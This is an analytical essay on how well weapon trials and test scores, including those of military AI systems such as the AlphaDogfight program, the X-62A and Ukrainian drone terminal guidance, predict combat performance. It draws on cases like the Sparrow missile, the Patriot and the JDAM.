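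So the same weapon can look very effective against one enemy and ineffective against another. Biddle also finds that the standard measures of military capability in political science predict the results of real fighting no better than a coin toss. If that is right, adding a very accurate measurement of a guidance program to those measures would not improve them much.

A student quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money (2006), an academic blog, asked how Biddle's theory could explain the Korean War in 1950, when a much larger Chinese army defeated American forces that had better technology and, supposedly, better force employment. The theory allows for this, since Biddle accepts that numbers or technology can sometimes overwhelm skill. The example may also be weaker than it looks, because hiding from superior firepower is a large part of the modern system, and the Chinese troops did this well. They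 marched at night and hid by day, so several hundred thousand of them entered Korea before the Americans grasped how many there were.

Technology can also be enough by itself. Lawyers, Guns & Money points out that Biddle thinks the American-led coalition's technology would probably have beaten Iraq in 1991 even without its advantage in skill. Technology and skill together explain why the coalition's losses were so low. B therefore can't use this theory to dismiss a technological lead, particularly if its own forces are clumsy. The theory also covers only conventional fighting for territory on land. It would apply if B's drones were supporting an invasion of the province, but not if B used them only to bomb A's cities.

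The liveliest dispute concerns drones. Biddle (2023) argues in *Why New Tech Hasn't Revolutionized Warfare in Ukraine* that the fighting there shows gradual change rather than a revolution. According to a summary by the Saltzman Institute at Columbia University, his case is that both sides adapted their methods to the new equipment and so removed much of its effect, and that the results have looked more like those of the world wars. Ukraine's former defence minister Zagorodnyuk (2026) takes the opposite view in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. Some of the evidence has changed since 2023. According to the Hoover Institution, Ukrainian ground robots were carrying out thousands of missions a month by mid-2026, and troops increasingly used them to take and hold ground. A brigade can buy 77 of the robots for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle.

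Robots that take a trench are hard to fit into a theory about how soldiers avoid exposure, so I think the 2023 argument may need revising.

Even so, Zagorodnyuk presents the revolution as a change in doctrine. The article *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* also describes a change in the character of war, and credits Ukraine's decentralised decisions and its quick links between sensors and weapons. On either view, B would need to know how A uses its drones as well as how good they are.

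It is hard to tell in peacetime how well a military would use its forces. Poor use is easy to identify after a defeat, but a rival has to judge beforehand. Observers can at least look for the specific practices that make up the modern system. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, however, analysts studied Russian doctrine and training, and most were more impressed than Russia's later performance justified.

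### Two forecasts that missed in opposite directions

In late 1990 American officials and scholars tried to estimate the casualties from driving Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* says many of the scholars used models and data designed for a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the estimates. A press report in September put the government's estimate at 20,000 to 30,000 Americans dead and wounded. In December, military medical staff reportedly told the defence secretary to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. As late as mid-February the army's personnel command forecast 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat.

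The ground war lasted about 100 hours. Over the whole war, US forces suffered 148 killed and 467 wounded in action, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016). The December forecast was more than 30 times too high for casualties and 47 times too high for deaths. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution came closer with a computer model, but Epstein's lowest estimate, 1,049 deaths, was still seven times the real number.

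In the Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991), Epstein explained what had gone wrong by saying that the Iraqis had not resisted, and "if war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but much of what the president needed to know was whether the enemy would fight. The political scientist John Mearsheimer made the most accurate of the well-known forecasts. He compared the quality of the two armies without a computer model and predicted a victory within a week and fewer than 1,000 American deaths, though one good forecast may have been luck.

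The attacker's plan mattered too. The Dupuy Institute thinks the early estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force. Partly because such an attack seemed likely to cause so many casualties, the administration approved a larger one that went round the Iraqi flank. Some of the forecasts may therefore have been reasonable for an operation that never took place, but this can't justify the army's February figure, because the new plan was in place by then. Nearly all the scholars got the broad result right. Brookings notes that they expected a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam.

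Forecasters were wrong about the broad outcome of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Cohen and O'Brien (2024) collected 181 analyses, mostly think tank reports and major media articles, and found wide agreement that Russian forces could surround or seize Kyiv within days and defeat Ukraine's army within weeks. Two weeks before the invasion, the most senior American officer reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours. Instead, Russia failed to suppress Ukraine's air defences, had trouble supplying its columns, and withdrew its troops from around Kyiv after a few weeks.

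The totals did not show how few troops Russia could bring to the fight. It had about 175,000 on the border at the end of 2021, fewer than Ukraine's entire active force, for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. In a foreword to the study, the historian Hew Strachan blames the habit of starting from published tables of troops and equipment, because their exact figures draw attention away from morale and the will to fight. But the analysts had also considered force employment, and misjudged it. They praised Russia's reorganised battalions, its large exercises and its experience in Syria. Cohen and O'Brien fault them for taking choreographed exercises at face value and for almost ignoring corruption and supply.

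Some specialists think this criticism goes too far. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) accepts that Russia did much worse than most analysts had expected, but warns against sweeping conclusions about Russian military power. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) responds to the study by arguing that wars are inherently hard to predict. Strachan concedes that some of the forecasts looked better by 2024. People also remember these two wars partly because the forecasts failed so badly, so the two cases can't show how often such forecasts fail.

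In 1991 the forecasters expected the attackers to suffer far heavier losses than they did, and in 2022 they expected the attack to be far easier than it was. Both times they overrated an army that had plenty of equipment but used it badly. Biddle says that counting equipment tends to produce this error. Attested scores would not have helped. If Russia had proved in January 2022 that the targeting software on its newest bombers was excellent, the proof could have been genuine and would still have given analysts one more reason to expect Kyiv to fall.

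### Could an AI commander narrow the gap?

So far A's AI has only steered interceptors. Software could also pick drones out of a noisy radar picture, assign each one to a crew, or plan the defence of the whole province. It would then do part of the force employment itself, so a test of it would cover more of what decides the war.

Such software could improve several steps in the table at once. If it raised both detection and timely launches to 0.90, A would destroy about 37 per cent of B's drones instead of 27. Even if it made detection, launching and guidance perfect, the share would reach only about 48 per cent, because the data link, the airframes and the warheads would still fail as often as before. Software might also reduce some of those failures, for example by letting an interceptor find its own way when the link drops, but it can't increase the number of interceptors A has.

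Planning offers larger gains, since a good plan can conserve interceptors and keep vehicles out of sight. But testing a planner requires a simulated campaign, and its designers must assume how soldiers behave, how fast supplies arrive and how the enemy responds. These assumptions went wrong in 1991, and no attestation could show that they suit a war between A and B. The two states could run the planner through many simulators, varying the soldiers' courage and the quality of supply, and see whether it does well in all of them. That would be better evidence than a single score, but only for the kinds of war the simulators cover.

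The planner also needs accurate reports. Millett and colleagues give the example of the German army after its victory over Poland in 1939. Its officers could report their own units' weaknesses freely, and the general staff used the reports to retrain the army before it attacked France. By contrast, CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, lists falsified reports among the explanations that specialists gave for the Russian army's failure in 2022. Even an excellent planner would send out battalions that did not exist if reports falsely listed them. It might detect some false reports by comparing them with fuel use or satellite photographs, but A would have to prove that separately.

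In the 1990s many American strategists expected near-complete knowledge of the battlefield to let the United States dictate the course of its wars. Strachan, who expects AI to revive such hopes, points out that this knowledge produced some stunning individual successes but did not bring the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to a satisfactory end.

Robots might change this more than planners do, because much of the modern system depends on frightened people doing difficult things without supervision. A planner can order troops to disperse but can't make them good at it. If A's front line were mostly machines, their tactics would be software, which A could test and attest much as it does its guidance program. The ground robots in Ukraine are a step in that direction, but people still have to supply, repair and replace them.

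People also have to follow the plan. According to CNAS, Russia's initial plan in 2022 reflected neither its doctrine nor its past exercises, and put no single commander in charge. Even if A proved that its planner is the best in the world, its president could overrule the planner on the first night and send every interceptor to guard the capital.

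## How well have weapon tests predicted performance in war?

The six-step chain in which A's interceptors destroyed 27 per cent of B's drones used invented numbers. In 1968 the US Navy worked out real figures for the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that American fighters carried over Vietnam. About 57 per cent of shots succeeded in tests of newly made missiles, but only 13 per cent in combat.

### What the trials promised

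The Sparrow steers towards radar waves that the fighter bounces off its target, so the crew has to keep the radar locked on until the missile arrives. The Navy wanted it to destroy bombers too far away to see. The Navy's engineers trusted the missile enough to leave the gun out of the F-4 Phantom, which joined the fleet in 1960, and the Air Force bought the aircraft without a gun too.

An aviation forum thread, *AIM-7 Sparrow*, gives the missile's success rate in pre-war tests as 71 per cent. The contributor who posted the figure took it from Marshall Michel's book *Clashes* and still hoped to see the original test reports. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2015) quotes another historian's finding that the Sparrow succeeded half as often in test flights as the Sidewinder, a simpler heat-seeking missile. The two claims can't describe the same trials, because the Sidewinder's success rate would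 then be 142 per cent. The Navy's figure of 57 per cent has a clearer origin and is a safer starting point, although it comes from wartime production tests.

The trials also used the wrong targets. Fino explains that both services tested their missiles mostly against aircraft that flew high and didn't manoeuvre, because they expected to fight Soviet bombers. In 1964 the Air Force planned to fire 46 Sparrow missiles to evaluate its new F-4s. Crews launched four, and none produced a usable result because the scoring equipment failed. The evaluators were still optimistic about the aircraft's ability to deliver its missiles.

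Over North Vietnam, the targets were small, agile fighters that often flew low. Early in the war, American crews launched 340 Sparrows and scored 27 hits, or 8 per cent, according to CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*. The Sidewinder's hit rate was 16 per cent.

### Where the shots failed

The Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out why. Ault's team visited factories, depots, carriers and squadrons, and published its findings as Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault Report. American crews had by then fired almost 600 missiles of both types, and the team expected about one kill for every ten firing attempts in similar fighting. For the Sparrow it broke the record down by step:

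| Step | New missiles in production tests | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system and missile guidance both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Missile motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew fires correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All steps succeed | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The success rate fell from 57 to 23 per cent in the United States, with no enemy present, because the missiles and aircraft came from ordinary service instead of a production test. In combat it fell further, to 13 per cent. That is higher than the 8 per cent because the team used a different set of firings.

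Maintenance explains much of the first fall. According to a history of guided weapons by CSBA, a Washington think tank, the Navy handled Sparrows ashore like ordinary bombs. At sea, catapult launches and hard landings shook vacuum-tube electronics. Naval Air Systems Command found that a guidance unit sent back to the United States for repair was away for at least 270 days. The control system on the newer F-4s failed every five to ten hours, and squadrons could count an aircraft as ready to fly while that system was broken. The missiles' motors often failed to fire because engineers had adapted a missile designed for rail launch so that the aircraft could eject it instead.

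The figure for crews fell furthest in combat, from 0.96 to 0.68. In a tight turning fight, the minimum and maximum firing ranges could be as little as 500 feet apart, and the cockpit instruments didn't show them reliably. The Sparrow also took about five seconds to launch after the crew decided to fire. CSBA reports that crews attempted 331 Sparrow shots between 1965 and 1968, more than a third of them outside the missile's limits. Some crews had never fired a missile before. *Improve F/A-18 Super Hornet Training and Readiness* (Scarbro, 2019) notes that F-4 crews also flew more ground-attack missions than air-to-air ones.

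The rules of engagement took away the Sparrow's main advantage, its long range. A few enemy fighters might be in the air among hundreds of American aircraft, and the F-4's radar couldn't tell them apart. Commanders restricted long-range shots for this reason, and crews who had nearly shot down friendly aircraft were reluctant to take them anyway. Only two of the Sparrow's 56 kills in the war came from beyond visual range. The table doesn't show the effect of the rules directly, since it counts only missiles that crews tried to fire, but the rules pushed crews into close fights, where the missile was hardest to use.

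Ault's team therefore found no single fault to fix. It also criticised the production tests for concentrating on the missile instead of the whole system and for not resembling combat. State A's agreed test has the same weakness.

The Sparrow succeeded half as often as the Sidewinder in test flights and about half as often in Vietnam, at 8 per cent against 16 early on and 11 against 19 in 1972–73. The two missiles worked differently and crews used them differently, so some of this agreement may be coincidence. But it suggests that a test can rank two weapons correctly while badly overstating how well either will do. B might reasonably believe that a program scoring 950 is better than one scoring 700 without believing that it will stop 95 per cent of what it faces in war.

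### From 8 per cent to 51

The U.S. Air Force judges that modest design changes to the Sparrow during the war made no significant difference. Training helped the Navy more. In 1969 the Navy opened its Topgun school, where crews practised against aircraft that resembled the enemy's. Its F-4s had shot down three aircraft and lost six in the last 13 months of the earlier campaign. From January 1972 to January 1973, Navy fighters shot down 24 aircraft and lost two, with Sidewinders rather than Sparrows scoring 23 of the kills.

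About 66 per cent of the Sparrow missiles that the US Air Force and Navy fired in 1971–73 malfunctioned, so even perfect crews shooting at targets that never turned would have hit with at most about 34 per cent.

By the 1991 war against Iraq, the Sparrow's hit rate had reached 51 per cent, according to CSBA's data, but other counts differ widely. Logistics records list 88 missiles and 32 hits, or 36 per cent, but may include missiles that crews lost to sand or rough handling. CSBA prefers, in its history, a count of 42 missiles and 32 hits, or 76 per cent. That count covers only engagements in which an Iraqi aircraft went down, so it leaves out any encounter where every missile missed, which could inflate the rate. Even the lowest figure is more than four times the early Vietnam rate.

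Better missiles must explain part of the rise, since a missile that malfunctions two times in three can't hit half its targets. Solid-state electronics had replaced vacuum tubes, and the missile's seeker and the fighters' radars could now pick out low-flying aircraft against the ground.

Some users of the Sparrow missile did much better than others in 1991, and the missile itself was not the reason. Higby (2005), in *Promise and Reality*, counts 21 Sparrows launched by Navy and Marine fighters, for one kill. Air Force F-15Cs launched 67 and shot down 23 or 24 aircraft. The F-15C pilots trained only for air combat, and their radar could recognise types of enemy aircraft. Navy and Marine crews spent much of the war bombing or patrolling over water. The gap is too wide to ignore, though its size may be misleading because there were few shots and the records are uncertain.

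The enemy was also easier to hit. Higby notes that Iraqi pilots took no evasive action after radar locked on to them, and that American radar aircraft gave the fighters a far better picture of the sky than crews had in Vietnam. In January 1999 American fighters fired three Sparrows and three missiles of newer types at two Iraqi MiG-25s. All six missed, and both aircraft escaped. One encounter proves little, but the earlier hit rate may not hold against pilots who take evasive action.

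The missiles, the crews and the opponents all changed between 1973 and 1991, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. Better missile reliability probably mattered most, because without it the changes in crews and opponents could not have raised the rate much above a third.

### Patriot and the argument over what happened

People roughly agree on how many aircraft the Sparrow shot down, but the Patriot's record in the same war is still disputed. The US Army had designed this ground-launched missile to shoot down aircraft and then adapted it to stop ballistic missiles. By the usual count, it had succeeded in all 17 of its pre-war intercept tests. The modified Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991 flew faster than the standard Scud and tended to break up as they fell, so Patriot crews had to find the warhead among the pieces.

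In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the missile had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. After the war the Army claimed success against about 80 per cent of Scuds in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel, and in 1992 it lowered these figures to about 70 and 40 per cent. Part of the confusion was over the word "intercept". An Army general told Congress that it had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths, so the Scud's warhead could still have landed and exploded.

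MIT physicists Theodore Postol and George Lewis studied television footage of the engagements. They saw Patriots explode well away from their targets and warheads hit the ground, and concluded that the success rate was probably below 10 per cent and might be zero. Defenders of the Patriot replied that news cameras were too slow, since both missiles moved tens of metres between frames. This is a fair objection to measuring distances from the film, but it doesn't explain the explosions on the ground.

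The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the Army's evidence in 1992. It found strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. The Army itself had high confidence of success in about 25 per cent. The GAO could not tell whether the Patriot had failed in the rest, because the Army hadn't collected the necessary data. The Army kept its estimates of 70 and 40 per cent.

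Independent reviewers have mostly found the critics more persuasive, and the Army's high figures are hard to defend. But nobody measured the actual result, so no trial can be shown to have predicted it. Exaggeration is also an old problem in air warfare. CSBA's 2015 study of air combat cites estimates that American fighter crews in the Second World War overstated their victories threefold and bomber crews tenfold. Even after a war between them, A and B might disagree about how many drones A's interceptors had stopped.

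The Patriot's worst failure involved software. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there never fired at it. The GAO traced the failure to a tiny rounding error in the computer's timekeeping, which grew the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours the clock was off by a third of a second, so the radar searched for the Scud more than 600 metres from its actual position. Corrected software arrived the next day. The designers had expected a battery to run for a few hours and then move. A test of that length could have given a perfect score, and an attestation would have shown that the battery at Dhahran was running the tested program.

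### A bomb that worked as tested

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one by adding steerable fins and a satellite navigation receiver. In trials in the late 1990s, American crews dropped several hundred. About 95 per cent worked, and half landed within roughly 10 metres of the aim point. During NATO's 1999 war with Yugoslavia over Kosovo, B-2 bombers dropped about 650. About 96 per cent worked, and they hit most of their intended targets.

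The trials had much in common with the war. In both, crews dropped the bomb from high altitude on a fixed point whose coordinates they knew. Weather hardly mattered, because the bomb's guidance didn't require a view of the target. The defenders could shoot at the aircraft but could do little to the bomb once it was falling. The bomb also depended on satellite signals, which Yugoslav forces didn't effectively jam. The Excalibur artillery shell, which also used satellite guidance, later faced effective jamming in Ukraine.

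On 7 May 1999 a B-2 dropped five of these bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs hit where the crew had aimed them, but American planners had given the crew the embassy's position, mistaking it for that of a Yugoslav arms agency. Range tests could have predicted how close the bombs would fall to their coordinates, but not whether the coordinates were right.

### Who runs the test

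The Sparrow's testers expected the wrong war, but sometimes the people in charge of a weapon don't want to know how it performs. The US Navy's torpedo station at Newport developed the Mark-14, the main torpedo of American submarines in the Second World War. CSBA describes how submarine crews discovered in 1942 that it ran about 10 feet deeper than set. Correcting the depth revealed that its magnetic exploder was defective, and that fault had in turn hidden a contact exploder that tended to fail on a perfect right-angled hit. Submariners found most of these faults in the field, while the station resisted realistic testing. The Navy took 21 months of war to fix the torpedo.

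Each American military service ran operational tests of its own weapons, and officers who wanted a programme to survive could influence how hard the tests were and which results reached Washington. This worried Congress, which in 1983 created a separate office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The director reports to the secretary of defence and to Congress. Before a major weapon can go into full production, the director must tell them whether its tests were adequate and whether they showed that it would work in combat.

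The new office soon faced a difficult case, the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that had struggled to find and hit its targets. After realistic trials in 1985, the defence secretary cancelled the gun, on which the Army had already spent about $1.8 billion. The office's director cannot veto a weapon but can publish bad results that a developer would rather withhold.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 46 people, roughly half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress warned that testers would find fewer faults before weapons reached the troops. At the time, the Pentagon was buying more weapons that use AI.

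An independent office of this kind would help State A judge its own interceptors. It would persuade State B less, because it would still be part of A's government. B would have more reason to believe the office if it had a record of publishing embarrassing results.

### The weapons that nobody writes about

Tests predicted combat best when the weapon did the same task on the range as in war and the enemy had little chance to interfere. The JDAM's trials met both conditions, and the Sparrow's pre-war trials met neither. Fleet firings came much closer to the Sparrow's combat record than production tests did, even though nobody was fighting back, because the missiles had been through the same depots and storerooms as the ones used in war. A could learn a lot by having ordinary crews launch interceptors, chosen at random from its units, at real drones. B would learn more from an attested record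 of such firings than from a longer simulator run.

B can't tell from these few cases how often tests mislead, however, because historians and investigators don't choose which weapons to study at random. The Navy ordered Ault's five-team review because the missiles were failing, and wouldn't have ordered one if they had performed as expected. Suppose that out of 100 weapons, 70 perform in war about as their tests predicted and 30 do much worse. If historians write about 20 of the failures and only five of the others, 80 per cent of the published cases will be failures, although the true share is 30 per cent.

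Cancelled weapons also make tests look less accurate than they are. The Sergeant York never went to war, so there is no combat record to show that its testers were right. Weapons that do badly in trials are often cancelled, so those that reach the battlefield have mostly passed. When some of these fail, people blame the tests, but combat records don't show the correct warnings that led to cancellations.

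The evidence is also biased in the other direction. Some weapons never face a serious enemy, so their faults stay hidden, and governments classify many poor results. The Sparrow's 1991 record might have looked worse if more Iraqi pilots had tried to evade it. It is hard to say which bias is larger. B would be wrong to assume from the Sparrow that A's 95 per cent will shrink to about a quarter of its value, or from the JDAM that it will hold. B would do better to ask how closely A's test resembles the attack B is planning.

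## How have military AI systems performed outside their tests?

In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced American fighter pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. This is probably the best-known score of any military AI. No air force has publicly sent an AI-flown fighter into combat, so test flights are the nearest check on that score. Small drones have gone beyond test flights. The US Army tried several types in a large exercise in July 2026, and Ukrainian drone pilots use AI guidance in war.

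### Five fights in a simulator

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether software could learn the basics of air combat. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who organised the contest, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator in which eight teams trained programs. Heron Systems, a small company, won the tournament by beating Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its program then fought a graduate of the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, call sign Banger. The program won mostly with fast, accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft first passed each other. Banger survived those early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard enough to prolong it, but the program still won.

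Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. At the usual 95 per cent level, five wins out of five are consistent with a true win rate as low as about 48 per cent. The fights were one-sided, which suggests that the program was better than Banger in that simulator, so the more serious doubt is about the simulator.

The simulator in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, without sensor noise, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) by Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built Lockheed's entry. The programs could adjust their controls 50 times per simulated second. In a real fight, a pilot has to find the other aircraft by eye or radar and can lose track of it. The organisers gave Banger, the human pilot, a virtual-reality headset that displayed similar information, but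 he still had to read the display and move a stick.

In DARPA's dogfight simulation, an aircraft's gun did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the aircraft's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. Real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim where the target will be. The simulator had no bullets, so pointing straight at the target was enough, and a program with perfect position data can do that very well. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that a DARPA commentator credited Heron's program with "superhuman aiming ability" but claimed success only in one limited scenario.

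Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. The two programs therefore had the same perfect record against human experts, but one beat the other 16–4. Likewise, if State A's interceptor program scored 1,000 out of 1,000, State B would learn only that the test was too easy to show the program's limits.

Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran DARPA's programme, attached "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" to the result. "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," he told Fortune (2020).

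### What the X-62A flights added

DARPA and the Air Force moved on to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that an AI program can fly while a human pilot sits ready to take over. Their tests added real conditions a few at a time:

| Date | Aircraft | Opponent | Source of the opponent's position | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Human in the simulator | Simulator | 5–0 to the AI |
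| December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft | Simulation | "Some differences" from simulator results |
| September 2023 | X-62A | F-16 with a human pilot | Not the X-62A's own sensors | Win rate withheld |
| April 2026 | X-62A | T-38 training jet | Infrared sensor on the X-62A | 27 intercepts in eight flights |

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions differences between the agents' results in simulation and in live flight. The programme manager expected such differences and reported no major problems, but DARPA did not publish what they were. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights.

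Safety was one reason for the changes. The programs that won in the simulator had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including limits that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Engineers sometimes loaded new software while the jet was in the air. An attested score from the 2020 simulator would therefore not have covered the software that flew the X-62A.

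In September 2023 the AI-flown X-62A and a human-flown F-16 flew nose to nose at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence that AI can fly a fighter safely close to another aircraft, but weaker evidence about winning, partly because the 2,000-foot minimum excluded the distances at which the simulated guns had done most damage.

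Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that the officials in charge wouldn't reveal how often the AI won, citing national security. The figure may have been disappointing, or it may have been a good one that would have helped an enemy judge the software. The programme manager also argued that the flights were about safety and that asking who won missed much of what they tested, which is reasonable for a first trial. But a rival has no published score from the flights to show how well the simulator's 5–0 result held up in the air.

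In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A work still lacked. Flights in April 2026 added a real sensor, an infrared pod that detects the heat of other aircraft. The pod tracked the T-38 and sent its position to the AI, which steered the X-62A into position to attack. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) both report a total of 27 intercepts. Lockheed made the sensor and developed the AI. Its announcement doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the 27, and it doesn't mention whether the T-38 tried to get away.

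The Air Force has since fitted standard F-16s with a kit that lets a pilot hand control to an AI program by flipping a switch. The first of these jets were flying under AI control by mid-2026, six years after the 5–0 result. James Valpiani, who oversaw the 2023 dogfights as head of the test pilot school and later managed the work at DARPA, told DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern war.

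### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

The Army gave its own AI equipment a harder trial in Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 20 to 29 July 2026. More than 8,500 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division took part, according to *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) by DefenseScoop, whose reporters spent four days there. The soldiers tried nearly 100 technologies against a regiment that specialises in playing the enemy and chose its own tactics. The Army wanted to test many drones and its new command network, which combines battlefield data into one picture and runs AI planning tools.

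The temperature at the Mojave exercise was around 43°C on one of the days that reporters attended, and at one point reached 50.5°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. Servers overheated and batteries would not charge. Soldiers soaked T-shirts in iced water and laid them over the failing equipment. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett flew the Bolt-M, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril, and had to keep it moving because it overheated if it hovered for long. An Anduril spokesperson said the drone had already been tested in hot and cold conditions, according to *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 recounts a Wall Street Journal report. Anduril is changing the drone's cooling, its software and the instructions for using it.

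Soldiers flew drones for at most half of their maximum flying time, without any AI assistance. Anduril lists the Bolt-M's range as more than 12 miles, and Bennett had flown it less than half that distance. These short flights don't prove that the drones can't fly further. The soldiers chose to make more flights over shorter distances because they wanted to save batteries and avoid losing aircraft, and had to share the airspace. A group of five small drones had to turn back when three helicopters carrying senior officials entered the area.

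The need to carry batteries limited the drones in a way that no manufacturer's range figure includes. On the first day, scouts tried to carry a Neros Archer drone, its case and 11 batteries up to an observation post. The load exhausted them, and they settled on taking two batteries. If each battery gives the same flying time, this cut the drone's time in the air by more than 80 per cent, before any jamming. The simulated enemy also jammed the drones, and pilots lost their connection behind ridges. In one case they could restore it only by moving the antenna, which risked revealing their position.

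The causes were often hard to establish. One soldier reported that the Rogue 1, a drone made by Teledyne, took up to 10 minutes to assemble and pack away, and that its video lagged. A Teledyne spokesperson called the account of the lag "suspect" and asked what had gone wrong with the set-up. The Army had kept manufacturers out of the training area so that units would fight without their help, and the spokesperson complained that operators had received very little training. Another maker, Theiss, blamed slow launches on untrained operators, another company's radio parts and the use of drones more than three years old. Captain Ault's investigators had the same difficulty with the Sparrow missile. Manufacturers have good reason to separate their products' faults from users' mistakes, but B would face the drone and its user together.

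The equipment also had successes. An officer whose platoon was down to one armoured vehicle and a few soldiers used drones to destroy enemy vehicles without revealing the platoon's position. A water-cooled drone worked day and night, and a Shadow drone kept its connection under jamming. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott reported that new data-sharing tools cut the time needed to plan a mission and pass on the orders by two-thirds. 凤凰网 adds that AI has greatly sped up intelligence analysis and target selection across US forces, but this wasn't measured in the exercise.

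The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the command network was working and much better than in earlier trials, but not yet optimised, according to GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*. In August, DefenseScoop asked the Army's evaluators for their own results, but they had none to share yet.

B should be careful about taking comfort from such an exercise. The Army held it partly to check manufacturers' promises, so finding faults was one of its purposes, and the makers have since begun to fix some of them. Most of the faults were also outside the AI. Pilots flew many of the drones by hand, and none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said the drones they tested were connected to the command network, although Anduril said the Bolt-M was. The targeting software could have had a perfect attested score without changing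 how those flights went.

### AI guidance in Ukraine

The strongest wartime evidence concerns a narrow task, steering a drone over the last stretch to its target. Pilots steer many Ukrainian attack drones by watching video from an onboard camera, but jamming often breaks the radio connection as the drone gets close to its target. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target while the picture is still good, and software on the drone then uses the camera to steer it the rest of the way.

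CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that around 10 to 20 per cent of strikes succeed without this guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. With the guidance, Ukrainian units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, according to The Decoder. These are the most widely quoted figures on the subject, but they come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and defence manufacturers, not from measurements like the Navy's step-by-step record of the Sparrow. The manufacturers also have a commercial interest in high success rates.

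The figures also don't quite agree. CSIS describes guided strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 15 to 75 per cent is fivefold. A multiple of three or four fits only if the unguided rate was at the top of its range, and even tripling a rate of 20 per cent gives only 60 per cent. CSIS also notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces accept a strike within a reasonable distance of the target, so a drone that lands near a tank may count as a success without destroying it.

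The early users may also have been more skilled than average. Breaking Defense (2025) reports an estimate by CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar that about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance at the time, while the military wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. When a weapon is that scarce, commanders are likely to give it to good crews and save it for suitable targets. The success rate could fall as the guidance reaches average crews, although better software could raise it again.

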